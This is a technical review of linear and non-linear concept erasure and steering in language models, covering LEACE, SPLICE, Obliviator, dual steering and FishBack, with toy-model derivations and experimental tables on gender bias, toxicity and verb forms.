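In one dimension, A is the ratio of the standard deviations. Suppose both classes have mean 0, with variance 1 for W=0 and 4 for W=1. Matching the means changes nothing, and a classifier can still use the distance from 0 to guess the class. Matching the covariances doubles every embedding with W=0. If both classes are Gaussian, their distributions are then identical and no classifier can tell them apart.

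On the biographies, the second edit reduced the gender gap the most:

| Model | No edit | LEACE | Equal means | Equal means and covariances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.155 | 0.137 | 0.141 | 0.093 |
| GPT-2 | 0.168 | 0.093 | 0.094 | 0.070 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.143 | 0.133 | 0.139 | 0.085 |

Accuracy at predicting professions fell by at most 1.6 percentage points. LEACE may have had such a small effect on BERT because Singh and colleagues trained the profession classifiers after the edit. The effect was also small when Belrose and colleagues retrained their profession classifiers.

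In text generation with GPT-2 Large, matching the means lowered the share of toxic continuations from 25% to 16%, and matching the covariances too lowered it to 9%. The text also became less fluent. Its perplexity under a larger model rose from 24.7 to 28.0 with only the means matched, and to 30.7 with both matched. DExperts, one of the more compute-intensive methods in the comparison, reduced the toxic share to 2% with a perplexity of 27.2. Affine steering also requires a way to choose which embeddings to move. For gender, Singh and colleagues used a small neural network that was 96.8% accurate, and for toxicity they moved the embeddings that were closer to the toxic mean.

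### Keeping the information that a task needs

An eraser removes whatever linearly predicts the concept, including features that are only correlated with it. *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (Guerner, Liu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a model that uses "walk" only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. Suppose one axis represents number and the other represents the verb. Removing the number axis leaves all 0.88 bits of information about number, because the verb determines the number. Erasing that information would require removing the verb axis too.

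Guerner and colleagues therefore evaluate an eraser as if the two parts of the embedding varied independently. By this measure, the single direction that LEACE found for grammatical number in English verbs contained much of the information about number and little else. They also used such a direction to control verb number in the output of two language models, but this did not work for grammatical gender in French.

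The condition Pδ = 0 fixes which direction is removed but leaves some freedom in where the embeddings are mapped. LEACE uses this freedom to keep the edit small. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLICE, which uses it to preserve the covariance between the embeddings and a second label, such as profession. SPLICE makes the smallest edit that meets both conditions.

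They also prove that the choice makes no difference if one then trains a new linear classifier without a weight penalty. In the Gaussian example, (0.8λ₂, λ₂) and (0, λ₂) both depend only on λ₂, so a retrained classifier can make the same predictions from either. The choice does matter if the classifier is trained with a penalty, or if the next layer stays fixed, as it normally does in a language model.

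Holstege and colleagues tested the fixed case at the last layer of three Llama models, with prompts such as "The plumber wanted that". They wanted the choice between "he" and "she" to depend on facts, such as the difference between "waiter" and "waitress", and not on stereotypes about plumbers. Before the edit, one more point on a stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.6 to 4.0. After LEACE or SPLICE, the factor was between 0.79 and 0.88, which is close to no effect. The factors for one more point on the factual score were:

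| Model | No edit | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 15.7 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Llama-2-13B | 20.2 | 16.3 | 33.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 19.0 | 7.7 | 13.4 |

SPLICE always kept a stronger link to the facts than LEACE did. But LEACE kept factual behaviour closer to the original in both Llama 2 models, where SPLICE raised the factor by more than half. Preserving a covariance in the embeddings evidently does not preserve the model's output. Holstege and colleagues add that SPLICE can distort embeddings and sometimes fails in middle layers.

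### What a non-linear reader can still recover

How much of a concept survives linear erasure depends on how the data is distributed. If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, LEACE makes their distributions identical, so no classifier can tell them apart. But the concept can survive in real embeddings such as GloVe, where a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy after 35 rounds of INLP had reduced the linear classifier to chance.

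To hide a concept from non-linear probes as well, early methods mapped the embeddings into a larger space of non-linear features and erased the concept linearly there. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, point out that this protects only against probes that are linear in that space. Their method, Obliviator, trains a series of neural networks to reduce a measure of statistical dependence between the embedding and the concept. With suitable settings, the measure is zero only if the two are independent. Removing more of the concept tends to reduce task accuracy, though Akbari and colleagues found the trade-off milder for embeddings from more capable models.

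*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) uses an autoencoder to erase a concept. An encoder turns the embedding into a code z, and a decoder reconstructs the embedding from z and the concept's label. Training penalises both reconstruction errors and dependence between z and the label. Because the decoder receives the label separately, z doesn't need to contain it. Giving the decoder the opposite label produces a steered embedding.

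Simai and colleagues prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and z is independent of the concept, z retains as much other information as possible. Training on a finite sample may not achieve perfect reconstruction or independence. The proof also assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in the embedding, which the example of "walk" and "go" violates. In their experiments on BERT embeddings of biographies, professions could be predicted more accurately from their method's output than from Obliviator's at the same level of gender leakage, but a leakage test covers only the probes that were tried.

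There may be no general way to erase a concept so that non-linear probes can't find it either. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) calls the problem largely open. The exact method in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) requires that the embeddings take only finitely many values and that their distribution is known. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that it isn't feasible to prevent every non-linear probe from finding a concept without damaging the embedding, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, an embedding could contain the concept in encrypted form.

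### Later layers and new texts

Later layers of a language model can recover an erased concept because they compute non-linear functions. In the XOR example, the class means are equal, so LEACE changes nothing, but a layer that multiplies the two coordinates outputs −1 for one class and 1 for the other, which makes the concept linearly readable at the next layer. If the edit covers only one token position, attention can also bring the concept back from other tokens. Concept scrubbing removes linearly readable information about the concept at the input to each layer, but the layer can still use non-linear information that remains.

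The guarantee concerns loss, not accuracy, so a researcher who checks an eraser using only accuracy may find a probe that beats chance even though the eraser worked as intended.

The guarantee applies to the distribution on which the researcher estimated the means. If the mean difference on new texts is (1, 0.5) instead of (1, 0), the eraser from the Gaussian example leaves a difference of (0.4, 0.5), and a new probe can find the concept again. Even on texts from the same source, a small difference remains because the estimates come from a finite sample. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that a classifier can still be biased after erasure if the training data is unrepresentative, and they leave it to the user to check. The user can do this by fitting new probes to edited embeddings of the texts on which the system will run, separately for each subgroup that matters.

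## How can an edit change the concept and leave the rest of the output alone?

An ideal edit moves probability only between the two members of each counterfactual pair. If a model continues "He is my" with "father" or "friend", an edit from male to female should move the probability of "father" to "mother" and leave "friend" as likely as before. Adding a probe's weight vector to the embedding can change more than this, even when the probe is exact, as in the first toy model. Dual steering, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2026, adds the probe vector to the expected unembedding vector instead.

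We can compare the two methods in a new toy model with unembedding vectors (−1, 0) for "father", (1, 0) for "mother" and (0, 1) for "friend". The context embedding λ = (−1.5, 0) gives these tokens logits of 1.5, −1.5 and 0, and so probabilities of 0.786, 0.039 and 0.175. The log-odds of "mother" against "father" are 2λ₁ for every λ, so the probe β_W = (2, 0) with offset 0 satisfies the probing assumption.

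Adding 0.75·β_W moves λ to (0, 0) and raises the female share from 0.05 to 0.50, as the probe predicts. But all three logits are now 0, so each token has a probability of 0.333. This makes "friend" almost twice as likely as before, a side effect that Park and colleagues call leakage.

The edit leaves the logit of "friend" at 0 but raises its probability. The softmax divides each token's exp(logit) by the sum of exp(logit) over all tokens. The term for "father" falls from 4.48 to 1, while the term for "mother" rises only from 0.22 to 1, so the sum drops from 5.70 to 3. This raises the probability of every token whose logit stays the same.

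### Why adding the probe vector depends on the coordinates

As noted earlier, a model's output stays the same if an invertible matrix A turns every λ into Aλ and every γ into A⁻ᵀγ, where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse:

(Aλ)·(A⁻ᵀγ) = λ·γ.

The probe vector A⁻ᵀβ_W likewise gives every context its old score. But adding this vector in the new coordinates gives Aλ + t·A⁻ᵀβ_W, which corresponds to

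λ + t·(AᵀA)⁻¹β_W

in the old ones. Unless AᵀA only rescales β_W, this is a different edit. Changing the units of one coordinate, as in the earlier example with weights (3, 4), is a special case.

For example, suppose that we add the first coordinate of every embedding to its second, so that λ becomes (λ₁, λ₁ + λ₂). The vectors for "father" and "mother" stay the same, and so do the probe's weights, but the vector for "friend" becomes (−1, 1). The two versions of the model give the same probabilities in every context. Adding (1.5, 0) now has a different effect on "friend":

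| Version | λ before | "friend" before | λ after | "friend" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (−1.5, 0) | 0.175 | (0, 0) | 0.333 |
| Transformed | (−1.5, −1.5) | 0.175 | (0, −1.5) | 0.100 |

The female share is 0.50 after both edits, but whether "friend" gains or loses probability depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) proves that no rule can fix this using only the probe's weights. To see why in the toy model, suppose a rule turns the weights (2, 0) into a step (v₁, v₂). The weights are the same in both versions, so the rule gives the same step in both. The two edits match only if (v₁, v₂) equals (v₁, v₁ + v₂), so v₁ must be 0. Doubling the second coordinate also leaves the weights unchanged, so by the same argument v₂ must be 0, and the only consistent rule is to make no edit.

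Adding a difference in means avoids this problem, but projecting it out does not, because a perpendicular projection depends on lengths and angles. In a study of refusal, Arditi and colleagues made both edits to the model's vectors and reported the results as evidence for a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues argue that the two edits use the direction as different mathematical objects.

### Adding the vector in dual coordinates

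To turn a probe vector into an edit, one needs more information about the model, and the softmax provides it. Park and colleagues call the expected unembedding vector φ(λ) = E[γ | λ] the dual coordinate of λ. It transforms like the unembeddings, as β_W does, so adding β_W to it means the same thing in every version of the model. Dual steering looks for an embedding λ' with

φ(λ') = φ(λ) + t·β_W.

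In the toy model, φ(λ) = (P(mother) − P(father), P(friend)). Adding a multiple of (2, 0) changes only the first coordinate, so "friend" keeps its probability. At the start, φ is (−0.746, 0.175). With t = 0.373 it becomes (0, 0.175), which means that "father" and "mother" have a probability of 0.412 each. The embedding that produces these probabilities is λ' = (0, −0.855). The table follows both methods to stronger edits:

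| Female share | Euclidean steering: λ | "friend" | Dual steering: λ | "friend" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | (−1.5, 0) | 0.175 | (−1.5, 0) | 0.175 |
| 0.27 | (−0.5, 0) | 0.307 | (−0.5, −0.735) | 0.175 |
| 0.50 | (0, 0) | 0.333 | (0, −0.855) | 0.175 |
| 0.95 | (1.5, 0) | 0.175 | (1.5, 0) | 0.175 |
| 0.998 | (3, 0) | 0.047 | (3, 1.454) | 0.175 |

The dual path is a curve that first lowers the logit of "friend" to offset the shrinking sum, then raises it again. The two paths meet at (1.5, 0), so comparing them only at this endpoint would show no difference.

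Halfway along a straight line between the embeddings of two contexts, each token's probability is proportional to the geometric mean of its probabilities at the two ends. On the toy path, "father" has probability 0.786 at one end and 0.039 at the other, so its geometric mean is 0.175. "Friend" has 0.175 at both ends, so its mean is also 0.175. All three tokens have the same mean, so each gets probability 1/3. The midpoint of a straight line in dual coordinates instead gives the ordinary average of the two distributions, or the closest distribution to it that the model can produce. On the toy path, that average is 0.412 for "father" and leaves "friend" at 0.175.

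Geometric means give more weight to outcomes that are plausible at both ends. Park and colleagues saw this in MetaCLIP-2 when they interpolated between the captions "a black dog" and "a white dog". At the midpoint of the straight line, a picture of a black-and-white dog was much more likely than at either end. Interpolating in dual coordinates instead spread the probability over the pictures that matched either caption. In Gemma, a straight line between a context where the next word should be "Paris" and one where it should be "Berlin" passed through embeddings that made words such as "the" and "called" more likely.

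### The closest output with a given probe score

The two parts of Park and colleagues' theorem require very different assumptions. The first part is that dual steering changes the whole output distribution as little as possible for a given change in the probe's score.

Let L(λ) = log Σ_y exp(λ·γ_y), so that log P(y | λ) = λ·γ_y − L(λ). Substituting this into the definition of the KL divergence gives

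KL(P_λ₀ ‖ P_λ) = L(λ) − L(λ₀) − φ(λ₀)·(λ − λ₀),

where λ₀ is the embedding before the edit. The gradient of L is the expected unembedding vector φ(λ), so the gradient of the divergence with respect to λ is φ(λ) − φ(λ₀).

Now consider all embeddings with β_W·λ = c, and let λ̂ be the one with the smallest divergence. No small movement within this hyperplane can lower the divergence further, so the gradient at λ̂ must be perpendicular to the hyperplane. The only vectors perpendicular to it are multiples of β_W. Therefore

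φ(λ̂) − φ(λ₀) = t·β_W for some number t.

L is also convex, so any point that satisfies this equation has the smallest divergence on its hyperplane. Every point on a dual steering path therefore has the smallest divergence of any point with the same probe score. This is true for any β_W, even a random vector. With a bad probe, dual steering still keeps the output as close as possible to the original for a given probe score, but the output may not express the concept.

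Euclidean steering reaches a given score with the shortest step between embeddings. The other method solves the same problem but measures distance between outputs instead.

### What it takes to preserve everything else

The second part of the theorem concerns the off-target distribution P^Z, in which each pair counts as a single outcome. Suppose that the output is concept-factorizable at λ₀ and everywhere on the hyperplane. The probability of a paired token is then P^W times P^Z, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. Collecting the terms gives

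KL(P_λ₀ ‖ P_λ) = m·KL(P^W_λ₀ ‖ P^W_λ) + KL(P^Z_λ₀ ‖ P^Z_λ),

where m is the total probability of all the pairs before the edit. If the concept's probability is the same at every point of the hyperplane, the first term on the right is constant there. Minimising the whole divergence then also minimises the second term, so dual steering disturbs the off-target distribution as little as possible.

At a female share of 0.50 in the toy model, m is 0.825 and the first term is 0.414 for both methods. The off-target term is 0 for dual steering and 0.063 for Euclidean steering.

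The two conditions are demanding because together they amount to requiring that all pairs have the same difference vector, and Park and colleagues found that the concept's probability varies within real probe hyperplanes. Without factorizability, the first term averages how much each pair's split has changed. The point with the smallest total divergence may then include some off-target change, if that allows smaller changes within the pairs. The off-target term still can't exceed the total, so an edit with a small total divergence can't change the rest of the output much.

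Even under ideal conditions, the theorem guarantees only the smallest off-target change, which may not be zero. The change is zero in the toy model because two coordinates are enough to produce any positive probabilities for three tokens. Gemma-3-4B has far fewer coordinates than tokens, so it can't produce most distributions over its tokens.

The result also depends on the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence. At a female share of 0.50, each method wins by one of the two orders:

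| Divergence | Euclidean steering | Dual steering |
|---|---|---|
| KL(before ‖ after) | 0.477 | 0.414 |
| KL(after ‖ before) | 0.643 | 0.705 |

Park and colleagues show that this holds generally. If a linear probe reads the concept from φ instead of λ, adding its weight vector to λ minimises KL(after ‖ before) for a given score. This divergence splits in the same way, except that m is now the probability of the pairs after the edit. An edit can therefore reduce the divergence by moving probability away from the pairs, which is how Euclidean steering makes unrelated tokens more likely.

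There is a good reason to care about KL(before ‖ after). It is the amount by which the edit raises the cross-entropy on tokens drawn from the original model, and cross-entropy is the loss that language models minimise in training. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) uses the same link to argue that training itself ties a model to this measure of distance. For very small edits the order makes no difference, because both divergences are then approximately

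½·ΔᵀHΔ, with H = Cov[γ | λ],

where Δ is the change in λ. The matrix H is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors under the model's current probabilities, also known as the Fisher information matrix.

### Computing the path

No formula gives λ' directly from φ(λ'), so Park and colleagues follow the path in small steps. A small change Δ in λ changes φ by about HΔ. To move φ along β_W, one therefore has to solve HΔ = ε·β_W for a small ε. The algorithm repeats four operations:

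1. Compute the token probabilities at the current λ and, from these, the covariance matrix Cov[γ | λ].
2. Solve (Cov[γ | λ] + αI)·v = β_W, where I is the identity matrix and α is a small positive number.
3. Move λ a fixed distance in the direction of v.
4. Stop if the concept's probability has reached its target, and otherwise start again.

At the start of the toy path, the covariance matrix is [[0.267, 0.131], [0.131, 0.145]]. With α = 0, the solution points along (1, −0.91), so the edit lowers the logit of "friend" by almost as much as it raises that of "mother". The direction changes with the probabilities. It is (1, 0) at λ = (0, −0.855), and after that its second component is positive.

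The equation includes the term αI because φ(λ) is a weighted average of the unembedding vectors and can't leave their convex hull. In the toy model, "friend" has a probability of 0.175, so P(mother) − P(father) can't exceed 0.825, and no embedding corresponds to t = 0.8. Real contexts often start near such a boundary. If nearly all the probability is on "father" and "uncle", the covariance matrix contains information about the difference between these two vectors but almost none about the direction from "father" to "mother", so the equation without αI has no usable solution.

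With αI added to the covariance matrix, the part of β_W that the matrix doesn't cover is divided by α. Steps in those directions are Euclidean until words such as "mother" have enough probability to show up in the covariance. Park and colleagues used α = 0.005. They measured the cosine between β_W and the change in φ at each step. For dual steering, the cosine started low, rose as the output became more varied, and fell as the path approached the boundary on the other side. It stayed lower for Euclidean steering.

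Regularisation makes the practical algorithm only approximately independent of the coordinates, because the identity matrix does not transform with them. Yao and colleagues make the same point about the ridge penalty in probe fitting. The algorithm depends most on the coordinates in the first steps from a confident prediction, and a very large α would turn it back into Euclidean steering.

This also takes much more computation than adding a vector. Building the full covariance matrix takes on the order of kd² operations for k tokens and d coordinates, or about 10¹² per step in Gemma-3-4B. To reduce this, Park and colleagues use only the 20,000 most likely tokens, which made a negligible difference to the matrix. They also solve the equation by the conjugate gradient method, which multiplies the matrix by vectors without building it. Twenty such multiplications were enough, and they take about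 10⁹ operations in total.

### Tests on words and images

The experiments on Gemma-3-4B used four concepts: verb⇒third-person, verb⇒ing, verb⇒past and English⇒French. For MetaCLIP-2, Park and colleagues used synthetic pictures of coloured shapes, with concepts such as blue⇒red and yellow⇒green, and COCO photographs, with concepts such as dog⇒cat and carrot⇒broccoli. A photograph of a dog with a bicycle and one of a cat with a bicycle form a counterfactual pair. A photograph that shows both a dog and a cat has no counterpart, so it counts as neutral, and an ideal edit would not change its probability.

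They compared the two methods at equal values of the concept's actual probability, using three measures of off-target change:

- The total probability of all the counterfactual pairs should stay constant. If it falls, probability is leaking to neutral tokens.
- The KL divergence from the original off-target distribution to the new one should stay near zero.
- The ranking of off-target outcomes should stay the same. For each outcome, this measure multiplies its original probability by the change in 1/rank. If an outcome with a probability of 0.6 falls from first place to second, it contributes 0.6·(1 − ½) = 0.3.

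For the Gemma context "Author gives an insight into what it costs US taxpayers to build and", dual steering towards the third person moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". Euclidean steering gave a large share of the probability to "to" partway through the edit. In MetaCLIP-2, Euclidean steering of "a photo of one cat" towards dog made a picture of a cat and a dog the most likely image before it reached pictures of dogs. A picture with both animals fits both the start and the target of the edit, so this is the same effect as with the black-and-white dog.

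The averages over test contexts showed the same pattern. In the plots for English⇒French, yellow⇒green and carrot⇒broccoli, which all used the dual mean difference as the probe, Euclidean and dual steering both brought the concept's probability close to 1, but Euclidean steering did worse on all three measures. Park and colleagues report that dual steering kept its advantage with more concepts and with the primal mean difference as the probe.

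This is solid evidence for the last layer. The probing assumption fails for these probes, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the result, and the experiment could have gone against dual steering. The paper reports the results as curves and gives no overall figure for the size of the advantage. The tests cover only the next token or picture, and mostly simple grammatical and visual concepts. They don't show whether longer texts read better after dual steering, or whether the method helps with concepts such as truthfulness that have no list of word pairs.

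### When does Euclidean steering do as well?

Euclidean steering preserves the off-target distribution when the total probability of the pairs stays roughly constant along the steering path. The weight m in KL(after ‖ before) then doesn't change, and moving probability to neutral tokens doesn't lower the KL.

Park and colleagues describe a case in which this happens: nearly all the probability starts on paired tokens, and the vector raises the logit of every paired token by more than that of any neutral one. The probe (2, 0) in the toy model fails the second condition because it lowers the logit of "father" by 2 per unit while leaving that of "friend" unchanged. Adding (1.5, −0.855) to the starting embedding instead gives the dual steering result directly, at a female share of 0.50.

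In the experiments, the primal mean difference often nearly met this condition. For several concepts, adding it kept the pairs' total probability nearly constant and the off-target KL divergence low. This is probably because the vector points from typical base contexts to typical target contexts, and paired words have most of the probability in both. Even then, the ranking of the off-target outcomes could change considerably, and dual steering preserved it better.

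The choice of vector can therefore matter as much as the choice of method. If solving an equation at every step is impractical, one could try the primal mean difference first and check the total probability of the pairs.

### One covariance matrix for every context

The 2023 paper by Park and colleagues had already proposed a way to turn a probe vector into an edit that doesn't depend on the coordinates. It multiplies the vector by the inverse of a fixed covariance matrix:

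λ' = λ + t·Cov(γ)⁻¹β_W.

Here Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, with every token in the vocabulary weighted equally. The paper calls the corresponding inner product causal because, under it, concepts that can vary independently should have perpendicular directions.

A softmax gives all tokens equal probability at λ = 0, so dual steering would use the matrix Cov(γ) there. The causal inner product uses Cov(γ) at every λ. This saves compute because one needs to invert the matrix only once, but the edit can't adapt to the tokens that are likely in a given context.

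In the toy model, Cov(γ) is diagonal with entries 2/3 and 2/9, so the edit goes along (1, 0), the same direction as Euclidean steering in the original coordinates. The edit raises "friend" to 0.333 in both the original and transformed versions of the model, so removing the dependence on coordinates is not enough to stop leakage.

Park and colleagues now criticise the earlier approach for looking at differences between logits. Adding the male⇒female direction may change the logit of "queen" relative to "king" without changing the logit of "King" relative to "king", as intended. But the probabilities also depend on all the other logits. "Friend" in the toy model is an extreme case, because its probability nearly doubles while its logit stays at 0.

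### Carrying the method to inner layers

Most steering happens at inner layers, where a vector h passes through further layers before it becomes λ. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, extend the idea to these layers with the Jacobian J, the matrix that gives the change in λ for a small change in h. If an edit changes h by δ, then λ changes by about Jδ, and the KL divergence between the outputs is about

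½·δᵀGδ, with G = JᵀHJ.

The score of a probe β_W at the last layer changes by q·δ, where q = Jᵀβ_W. The smallest output change that raises the score by ρ comes from

δ = ρ·G⁻¹q / (qᵀG⁻¹q).

At the last layer, J is the identity matrix and this is a small step of dual steering. Larger changes take several steps, with q and G recomputed before each one. In practice, G also needs regularisation before inversion.

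For small steps, one can calculate how much this should help. A step along q itself that achieves the same score costs

(qᵀGq)·(qᵀG⁻¹q) / ‖q‖⁴

times as much KL divergence. This ratio is never below 1, and it equals 1 when G only changes the length of q and not its direction. In the toy model it is 1.79 at the starting embedding and 1 at (0, −0.855). The correction matters most when G treats different directions very unequally and q is spread over several of them.

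Measurements suggest that G is very unequal in real models. Its effective rank is roughly the number of directions that substantially influence the output. In GPT-2 Small, which has 768 coordinates per layer, the median effective rank was between 2% and 17% of 768, depending on the layer. In the early and middle layers of Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, it was below 0.2% of 4,096, or fewer than nine directions, although Wang and colleagues estimated it within a subspace of only 50 dimensions.

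They then steered verbs towards the third person, the "-ing" form and the past tense until the target form had 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the probability on the pairs. The table shows how many times larger the off-target KL divergence was with other methods than with FishBack. The figures are medians over cases where both methods reached the target.

| Other method | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
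|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive activation addition | 1.42 | 2.22 | 1.77 |
| Inference-time intervention | 2.01 | 3.08 | 3.61 |
| Affine steering (Singh and colleagues) | 1.97 | 2.75 | 2.11 |
| Same procedure, but stepping along q | 1.30 | 1.79 | 2.45 |

The last row is the most informative because its two methods differ only in the matrix. In that comparison, FishBack had the lower divergence in 80%, 70% and 87% of cases. It beat contrastive activation addition less consistently, and in GPT-2 Small the simpler method did better in almost a third of cases.

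The results for the two larger models come from their early and middle layers. At the deepest layers tested, about three quarters of the way through each model, FishBack was not significantly better than stepping along q. G was less unequal there, as the theory would predict.

Wang and colleagues define off-target change more narrowly than Park and colleagues. They look only at neutral tokens and rescale their probabilities to add up to one, so a shift of probability from the pairs to the neutral tokens doesn't count if it changes every neutral token's probability by the same factor. In the toy model, "friend" is the only neutral token, so this measure would be zero for every edit. The results therefore show that FishBack disturbs the relative probabilities of neutral words less, but not how much it reduces the leakage that Park and colleagues observed. The difference in definitions may also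 partly explain why FishBack's advantage was small in late layers of the larger models, while dual steering did clearly better at the last layer of Gemma.

*Stream separation improves Bregman conditioning in transformers* (Kerce, 2026) measured the matrix H at intermediate layers of small models that differed in architecture and training. In standard transformers, H had an effective rank of only 8 in a space of 516 dimensions. Splitting the vector that passes between layers into separate streams raised the effective rank by up to 22. Training every layer to predict the next token raised it by less.

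An effective rank of 8 means that most directions hardly affect the output, so a method that inverts the matrix depends heavily on regularisation. Kerce also reports that the cosine between a concept's primal and dual directions predicted how well steering worked at each layer, with a threshold near 0.3. If the result holds in larger models, computing this cosine would be a quick test to run before steering.

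### From one token to a whole text

An edit that barely changes each next-token distribution can still change a text considerably, because every altered word becomes part of the context for the next. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, address this by adding a separate vector u_t to the last-layer embedding at each position t. They don't use a probe. A program rates complete texts, for example by running generated code against tests, and the method adjusts the vectors to raise this rating minus a penalty,

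½·Σ_t u_tᵀF_t u_t.

The matrix F_t is the average of Cov[γ | λ] over texts that the original model generates up to position t. For a single context, uᵀHu equals the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the original token probabilities. If an edit raises all logits equally, this variance is zero and the output doesn't change.

The penalty leaves out how an edit changes later contexts. Entesari and colleagues prove that for small edits, the gradient errors from this omission and from using the original model's texts are only second order in the size of the vectors. The proof does not cover large edits. In the toy model, adding (1.5, 0) has a penalty of 0.30, but the actual KL(after ‖ before) is 0.64.

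The method was tested on answers to forum questions with four models of about 1 to 14 billion parameters, and on programming problems with three of these models. It achieved the highest rating in five of the seven combinations of model and task. In another, it tied with best-of-N, which generates the same number of texts without steering and keeps the one with the highest rating. In the seventh, another steering method, AISP, did better.

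A separate comparison, on 100 prompts with the smallest model, measured how much each method changed the output. The table gives the KL divergence summed over all positions in texts from the original model.

| Method | Mean rating | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty based on F_t | 9.60 | 47.5 |
| No penalty | 9.31 | 162.2 |
| AISP | 9.28 | 303.9 |
| Penalty on the length of u_t | 8.39 | 0.9 |
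| Best-of-N (256 texts) | 8.89 | not applicable |

The penalty based on F_t reduced the divergence by about 70% compared with no penalty and did not lower the rating. But the table doesn't show that this penalty is better than a length penalty. The length penalty was probably too strong, since the output barely changed, and a fair test would compare the two at equal divergence. The ratings for the forum answers also come from the same program that guided the search, so they may reflect quirks of that program instead of better answers.

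### Staying near natural embeddings

Some researchers try to limit the side effects of steering by keeping the edited vector close to those that real texts produce. Sarfati and colleagues (2026) and Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), both cited by Park and colleagues, learn a curved surface, or manifold, from a model's vectors and steer along it. If the days of the week form a circle, for example, an edit from Monday to Thursday would follow the circle instead of cutting straight across the middle, where real texts produce no vectors.

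Dual steering and manifold steering both avoid moving the embedding in a straight line, but for different reasons. Dual steering calculates its path from the model's softmax and needs no texts beyond those used to fit the probe. It limits the change in the output but doesn't account for whether real contexts produce embeddings like the edited one. Manifold steering controls where the embedding goes, and any benefit for the output has to be tested. Wang and colleagues object that methods of this kind don't guarantee that the direction they choose is optimal.

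The best choice probably depends on the layer. At the last layer, only the softmax remains, so an unnatural embedding does no harm if it gives the right probabilities. At an inner layer, the edited vector still has to pass through later layers, which were trained only on natural vectors. The Jacobian describes those layers accurately only near the current vector, so a large edit could benefit from staying on the manifold. Neither Park and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested manifold steering, so it is unclear which approach disturbs the rest of the output less for the same change in a concept.
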